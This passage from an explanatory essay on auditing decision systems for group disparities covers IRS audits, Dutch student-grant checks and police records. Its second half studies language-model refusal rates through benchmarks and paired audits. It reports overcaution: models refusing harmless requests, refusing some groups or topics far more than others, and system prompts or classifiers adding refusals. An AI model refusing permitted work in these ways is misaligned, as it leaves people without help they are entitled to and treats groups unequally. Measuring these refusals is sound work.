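| Total unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 |
| Overclaimed credits, true | 2.31% | 1.23% | +1.08 |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | +1.75 |

The simulated rankings all use the same returns, so the differences between them can't come from who filed or who claimed the credit. They come from what the system looks for and how well it predicts it. The IRS's main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits. A programme that looked for unpaid tax of every kind would audit Black claimants less often than others.

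Measured against equal audit rates, the target accounts for about 1.1 of the roughly 2 points. Prediction errors add about 0.7, and the last 0.2 could come from anything the simulation doesn't reproduce. Measured against a system that perfectly detects total unpaid tax, the target accounts for about 2 of almost 2.9 points. The target is the largest cause in both cases. It counts as part of the model here, like a threshold, although officials chose it.

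This is because Black claimants and other claimants tend to make different mistakes. Random audits removed a child or other dependent from about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. The credit's rules are hard on complicated households; an unmarried partner, for example, may not be able to claim a child they help to support. The largest sums of unpaid tax come from people who hide business income, and those people are disproportionately non-Black.

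The prediction errors may have a similar origin. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimed child is related to the taxpayer, and the father's name is missing more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns. A missing name may therefore be weaker evidence of an invalid claim on those returns. The middle term in Cai and colleagues' method measures this kind of difference.

Changing the target would raise examination costs almost tenfold if the number of audits stayed fixed, because audits of claimants with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 each, while other audits of claimants cost about $23. The researchers calculate that the extra tax detected would be worth considerably more than the added cost. The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to build their own version of the IRS's selection method, which is confidential. Their version produces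 a gap close to the real one, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it works the same way.

### Student grants in the Netherlands

A replay of the model would have missed much of the problem at DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive more money, and DUO sends inspectors to check that they do. From 2012 to 2023, it decided where to look using a simple scoring rule that gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and students who lived close to their parents. Staff then worked through the list and chose whom to visit.

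*Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms, follows the 2014 grant holders through each step. A non-European background means that the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

| Step | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
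| Selected for a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Compared with students of Dutch origin, these students were 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk score, 6.2 times as likely to be selected, and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong.

The published counts allow a decomposition with the risk categories (high, low and unknown) as the types. Staff selected about 3.7% of students with a non-European background and 0.6% of everyone else. Of that 3.1-point gap, differences in risk category account for 1.5 points at the selection rates for non-European students and only 0.3 points at the rates for everyone else. So manual selection within the categories accounts for about half of the gap on one convention and 90% on the other. (The counts by category add up to 3,180 selections instead of 2,810,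 probably because some visits never took place.)

Three categories are rather coarse. Staff started with the highest scores, where non-European students were most concentrated, so finer categories would attribute more of the gap to the scoring rule. But the 2019 figures suggest that the manual step also contributed. Non-European students were slightly less likely than Dutch students to get a high-risk score that year, partly because DUO couldn't score many of them without a parent's address. Staff were still 3.6 times as likely to select them as to select Dutch students.

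The foundation found no sign of staff prejudice, which is only one possible explanation. An earlier report, Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), points to the work instructions. These told staff to look for students registered near their parents, although the scoring rule already counted distance. Students registered 0 km from their parents' address had scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit. Because students with a non-European background more often lived near their parents, counting distance twice would have widened the gap. The instructions also excluded student houses from visits.

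The scoring rule shows why a decomposition can't rule out bias in a model. The rule gave nearly identical scores to students with the same education, age and distance, so a decomposition by those features would attribute almost the whole gap in scores to the mix of students. It would not test whether the rule was right to use those features. Algorithm Audit did test them, on students whom DUO had chosen at random, 387 in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Some distances did predict misuse, but the evidence for education and age was too weak to justify using them. According to DataGuidance, a legal news service, the Dutch data protection authority found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense".

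Education accounted for much of the gap. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of those in the lowest vocational courses and 13% of those at university.

It is harder to tell whether the groups misused the grant at different rates. Algorithm Audit attributes the many cases among non-European students mostly to excessive checking. More visits would produce more cases, but they wouldn't by themselves raise the share of visits that find misuse. Based on the counts, inspectors found misuse by about 60% of the non-European students they visited and 17% of the others. Misuse may have been more common among the non-European students, staff may have had stronger evidence in their cases, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. Algorithm Audit couldn't examine how inspectors reached their decisions.

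Only random checks could separate these explanations, but there were too few. The random samples contained about 25 cases of misuse in total. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 3% and 6%, DUO would have needed to visit roughly 750 students from each group. That is about half the number of visits it made in 2014, and more than 90% of the students would have done nothing wrong. The minister and DUO apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination.

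### What an auditor needs on file

DUO's case was traceable because somebody could count students at each step. A system that records only its alerts makes every method in this section impossible. These are the minimum records:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Each query, with its time, source, quality and the reason for it | Comparing or matching the query mix |
| The list as it stood at the time, with the source of and reason for each entry | Swapping or balancing the list |
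| Model version, settings and threshold | Reproducing the original alerts |
| All scores, including those below the threshold | Recounting alerts at other thresholds |
| What staff did with each alert, and under which instructions | Separating human decisions from the model's |
| Outcomes, and whether the check was random or targeted | Estimating missed cases |
| Group membership, or a tested estimate of it | Measuring any gap at all |

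In March 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advised police to test routinely for bias. Swapping the model can reveal bias from its design or training data, and swapping the watchlist can reveal bias from the list itself. In August the regulator reported on audits of five forces. It told them to keep clear records of what personal information they use, where it comes from and whom they share it with (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*). The forces accepted all 107 recommendations at least in part.

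Agencies often leave out group membership because they believe this keeps a system fair. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a Latin American model that scores children's risk of harm. Its developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status, yet indigenous children still received higher scores, and the exclusion only made the difference harder to monitor. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for use only in evaluation.

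The agency doesn't have to hold such data. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that earlier work on the Dutch grants had relied on surnames and assessments. The national statistics office then matched the students to its own records and released only totals for groups of more than ten. Where such matching is impossible, software can look for clusters of similar cases that a system treats unusually. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) presents one such tool, but human experts still have to work out who is in the clusters and whether the treatment is unfair.

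An auditor can find misuse in query logs without testing the model. In Buenos Aires, the law allowed police to use facial recognition to search only for people on a list of fugitives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that court-ordered examinations in 2022 found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list.

The regulator also demands that police hold images for no longer than necessary, which conflicts with keeping all this. Scores, image quality and the reason for a search take up little room and reveal much less than a face does, so a force could keep those for every query and store the pictures for only a small random sample. It could then rerun those queries and delete the pictures on a fixed date.

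## Do refusal rates measure the language model or its prompts?

A language model's refusals are alerts too, with prompts as the queries. A refusal is correct if the model should decline the request. The refusal rate is the share of prompts the model declines, so it depends on what people send as well as on the model.

Different tests of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, have produced refusal rates from almost zero to almost 100%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, gives a rate of 0.01% for Fable 5 on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two outside tests. Artificial Analysis found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to replace Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks in a general index. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology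 and cybersecurity questions.

The tests covered different parts of the system, since Anthropic left out the extra safeguards it adds in production. They also used very different prompts. A refusal rate, like the alert rates in the previous section, is an average over types of prompt, and whoever writes the test chooses how much each type counts.

### Where refusals come from

Developers train models to decline some requests. They may also run a *safety classifier*, a separate program that blocks conversations that look dangerous. A *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, can make the model more cautious. The user's wording can also lead to a refusal, because a harmless question may contain an alarming word.

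These refusals can look alike to the user. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5.1, the public version, has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity than Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users. If the two respond differently to the same biology prompt under the same instructions, retraining the model would be the wrong remedy. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests.

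Anthropic also measured the effect of the system prompt it uses on claude.ai, its consumer site, by running the same harmless requests with and without that prompt.

| Harmless requests refused | Model alone | With claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The extra refusals bought some safety. Fable 5.1 responded safely to 94.7% of harmful requests on its own and 99.5% with the system prompt.

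These rates are low, but they pool seven languages, so they can't show whether speakers of one language face more refusals than others. If each language had the same number of prompts and all of Sonnet 5's refusals on claude.ai were in Hindi, the model would have refused about 11% of Hindi prompts.

### Tests built to provoke refusals

For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, that resemble unsafe ones. They added 200 unsafe questions, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it. The researchers concluded that models were reacting to particular words.

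The 38% is an average over ten types of question, with 25 of each. Llama 2 refused 96% of questions that put violence or crime in a safe setting, such as a video game, and 12% of questions about public figures and places. A different mix of the same questions could have produced almost any rate between those two.

XSTest soon became easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test prompts to produce harder ones. One language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each into five harmless ones, and three others voted on whether the results were safe, which produced 80,000 prompts. The researchers then picked about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused.

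Choosing prompts because models refuse them raises the refusal rate. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full OR-Bench set and 99.8% of the hard subset, which was chosen this way. Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of the XSTest prompts but refused 38% of the hard subset. Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use.

The selection may also have favored harmful prompts that were wrongly passed as safe. By the researchers' own error rates, up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote could be harmful, or about 1,450 in the full set. Models should refuse these, so such prompts would be over-represented in the hard set unless a later check removed them.

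Even the ranking of models by refusal rate depends on the topic. Claude 3 Opus refused slightly more prompts than Llama 2 7B on the hard set as a whole (91% against 87%), but about half as many on prompts about sex (39% against 77%).

Models can differ widely in how often they refuse identical prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. Depending on the version, the target was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

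Some of those refusals were justified, since some of the prompts concern dangerous toxins. Weidener and colleagues therefore also used Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate for the riskiest targets minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the riskiest requests, so it must have refused more harmless ones.

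The odds of refusing were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other companies' models, though with so few models the true ratio could be anywhere from 6 to 78. One of these Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, refused only 0.23% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's own test, according to the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. A biologist who relied on that figure would have greatly underestimated how often the model would refuse their requests.

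Weidener and colleagues attribute the gap more to the service around Anthropic's models than to the models themselves. Their best evidence is a test of four other system prompts on five of the models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. A classifier that ignored the system prompt would explain the small changes in the Claude models, but so would training that made them less sensitive to system prompts.

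### Changing only the cue

A *paired audit* tests whether a model treats groups differently. The auditor sends the model the same request twice, changing only a cue to the user's identity, such as a stated nationality, a name, a dialect or a language.

Suppose a company's logs show that its model refuses 9% of prompts from group A and 4% from group B. An auditor sends the model the same 1,000 requests twice, once with a cue for group A and once with a cue for group B.

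| | Refused with B's cue | Answered with B's cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused with A's cue** | 40 | 30 |
| **Answered with A's cue** | 12 | 918 |

The model refuses 7.0% of requests with A's cue and 5.2% with B's, so the net effect of the cue is (30 − 12)/1,000, or 1.8 percentage points. Only the 42 requests with different outcomes matter to this result. If the cue made no difference on balance, about half of them would fall on each side. *McNemar's test* measures how far the actual split is from that:

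$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} \approx 7.7, \qquad p \approx 0.006$$

So chance would rarely produce a split this uneven. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.1 points.

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor should also send some requests twice with the same cue. If about 4% of those pairs disagree too, most of the 42 differences are due to randomness. But randomness alone would not favour one group, so the net effect would still need an explanation.

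The cue seems to account for 1.8 points of the 5-point gap in the logs. This doesn't show that the other 3.2 points come from what the groups ask about, or that this part of the gap is free of bias.

Suppose 40% of A's prompts and 8% of B's are about sexual health, and the model refuses 13.2% of those prompts and 3.2% of all others, whoever sends them. The difference in topics then adds 0.32 × 10 = 3.2 points to the gap in refusal rates. A decomposition like those in the previous section would attribute these points to the mix of queries. But if the questions are harmless, the refusals are mistakes that mostly affect group A, and better training would fix them. If the topic were forged passports, the refusals would be correct. People who don't know the users' groups have to judge a sample of the prompts to find out which is the case.

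The pairs and the logs may also contain different mixes of prompts. Suppose A's cue adds 6 points to the refusal rate for medical questions and nothing for other questions. If 30% of the pairs are medical, the auditor will measure an effect of 1.8 points. If 70% of A's real prompts are medical, the cue adds 4.2 points to A's rate. The auditor can avoid this by swapping the cues in prompts taken from both groups' logs.

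An artificial cue can also be stronger or weaker than a real one. Few people announce their ethnicity before asking a question, but a model may infer it from their dialect or from earlier conversations. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) uses the same base prompts to compare the effects of dialect with those of an explicit user profile. It is harder to change only the language of a prompt, because a translated word may sound more or less threatening than the original.

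Sometimes a gap is intended. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reports that the limits apply even when a teenager's question appears harmless. A paired audit by age would find this gap, but it wouldn't show whether the policy is sensible.

### What paired audits have found

In an early study, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Each request followed a short biography of an imaginary user and asked for a political argument or restricted information.

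The model refused 76% of requests for conservative positions from liberal users and 44% of those from conservative users. It refused 68% of requests for liberal positions from conservative users and 40% of those from liberal users. It also refused women's requests for restricted information more often than men's, and it refused Asian American users more often than users from other ethnic groups across all types of request. It treated fans of American football teams with conservative followings somewhat more like conservatives.

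The researchers kept only requests that the model had refused for some imaginary users and answered for others. That made the test sensitive, but it means the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

The biographies also differed in more than the trait under test. ChatGPT wrote them, and it always named the country that an Asian American or Hispanic user's family had come from, but not always for Black or white users. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, refusal rates for requests for restricted information differed significantly. Some of the apparent effect of ethnicity on those requests may therefore come from other details. They found no such difference for political requests, so those results are more convincing.

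Other audits change the group a prompt is about instead of the person asking. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) found that models tended to refuse more often when the prompt concerned a marginalised group, such as transgender people. Refusal rates were consistently among the lowest for Americans, Canadians and the French, and among the highest for Mexicans.

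A high refusal rate can mean that a model protects a group, such as by refusing to write insults about Mexicans, or that it excludes them, such as by refusing to discuss Mexican history. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) warns that raw rates combine both kinds of refusal, because test sets contain more toxic prompts about some groups than others. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 2% of harmless ones, whichever group they concern. If half of the prompts about one group are toxic and a tenth of the prompts about another are, the model will refuse 46% of prompts about the first group and 11% about the second, even though it treats both groups the same way.

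After adjusting for this, Al Hasan and Biswas still found differences. One model, Airavata, complied with 9% of harmful prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in the study. Models also refused some harmless prompts only because they mentioned a prominent identity group.

Refusal rates can also vary with the group shown in a picture. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about images of people. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time for Asian people and 35% for Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of the time for Asian people and 49% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The models differ so much that it makes little sense to ask whether AI in general refuses some groups more than others.

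Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, each pair written from opposing perspectives. Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 3% and Grok 4 almost none. These rates don't show whether a model is biased, because one that refuses 5% of requests could be refusing both sides equally or only one. Anthropic's main measure, even-handedness, compares the two answers in each pair. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% on its own and 95.7% with the claude.ai system prompt, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% and 99.0%. Claude models did the grading, which is a weakness, although in the 2025 test GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader on even-handedness 92% of the time.

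Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found quite different behavior from Sonnet 4.5, which repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. Both results can be right, because the quiz questions are about the model's own opinions, which Anthropic trains Claude not to volunteer, while the prompts in the paired test are mostly requests for arguments and analysis.

Some political gaps concern countries and languages rather than parties. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise leaders who restrict speech. Interpreting that result requires knowing how often the same models refuse to criticise other leaders. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Pan and Xu that Chinese models refused politically sensitive Chinese-language prompts much more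 often than models from elsewhere did.

### Bias tests that throw refusals away

Many bias tests examine what a model writes about different groups and discard refusals because they contain nothing to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, November 2026) shows that discarding refusals can hide a large disparity.

Researchers asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, working with the person. Another asked what someone should do in situations such as a request for housing help. Two of the models never refused, but the third, Llama 3.1, refused far more often when the person was North Korean than American.

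| Llama 3.1's refusals | North Korean | American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about feelings | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Questions about actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

The researchers then put the refusals back and ran seven common bias-scoring tools on all the responses. None identified the disparity, and several made it look smaller. Suppose, for example, that a model answers 30 of 100 prompts about group A and 70 of 100 about group B, and 10% of the answers in each group are offensive. Without the refusals, the two groups have the same rate. Counting refusals as inoffensive lowers the rates to 3% for A and 7% for B, so the group that the model mostly refuses to discuss appears to get better treatment.

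One tool, a dictionary of hateful words called HurtLex, did show a wider gap when the refusals were added back, but only because it split "can't" into two pieces and "can" was in the dictionary.

Language models used as judges did no better, because they saw one response at a time. A polite refusal looks harmless until someone compares it with the answer another group received. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend publishing each group's refusal rate next to the bias score for the answers. They also recommend a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer before answering. That seems right, since such disclaimers were more common for Americans among the responses that were not refusals.

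Refusals are easy to miscount. The researchers' software searched for phrases such as "I can't" and at first missed 20 refusals of North Korean prompts because Llama had used a curly apostrophe. Without those 20, the ratio for questions about actions would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. Li and colleagues had a similar problem because GPT-3.5 tended to steer teenagers to another subject instead of refusing in stock phrases. An auditor should therefore check the counting method separately for each group.

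The study shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is, since only one model refused anything. It also can't establish that prejudice about nationality caused the refusals. As the researchers acknowledge, Llama may have refused because it associated North Korea with sanctions. Testing several other nationalities, some under sanctions and some not, would help to separate the two explanations.

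### Test prompts and real traffic

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) compares a difficult test with ordinary use. The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to angry in either political direction. Questions about the US border, for example, might range from a calm request for its costs and benefits to a declaration that the country is being invaded. Another model scored the answers for five kinds of bias, including refusing political questions without good reason.

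OpenAI found little or no bias in answers to neutral questions and moderate bias in answers to angry ones, especially angry liberal ones. Unjustified refusals were rare. When OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias.

That estimate is so low partly because few people ask slanted political questions. OpenAI doesn't say how many do. If these questions make up 1% of traffic, up to 1% of the answers to them could be biased, and if they make up 0.1%, up to 10% could be. The estimate is reassuring about ChatGPT as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence of how ChatGPT responds when someone brings up politics. It also doesn't show whether one group of users gets more of the biased answers.

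A test modelled on real use can be too small to estimate the refusal rate precisely. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 legitimate requests about elections, based on patterns in actual conversations. The model refused one (0.33%), which is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%.

Samples of real traffic can also be biased. To check Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sampled people's conversations with two earlier models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did. However, people whom the earlier models had refused may have reworded their requests or gone elsewhere, so the sample could contain too few of the requests that a classifier is most likely to block wrongly.

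The best argument for deliberately provocative prompts is that they reveal differences in refusal rates with much smaller samples. Suppose a model refuses one group twice as often as another. If the rates are 0.4% and 0.2%, an auditor needs about 12,000 ordinary prompts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the prompts are provocative enough to raise the rates to 40% and 20%, about 80 from each group are enough. Cui and colleagues found that random samples of natural prompts produced very few refusals, so they wrote their own.

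However, the size of a gap on such prompts may be only weakly related to its size in ordinary use. A cue can change whether a model refuses a borderline request but have no effect on whether it answers a question about cooking. Auditors can also disagree about whether a model should answer a borderline request, and then it is unclear which group the model treated badly.

I think auditors should use provocative prompts to find disparities and real traffic to estimate how many people those disparities affect, and publish the two results separately. They should also break the traffic down by the kind of work people do. RefusalBench's questions about pathogen proteins would be a tiny fraction of all prompts, but they could be routine in an infectious disease laboratory.
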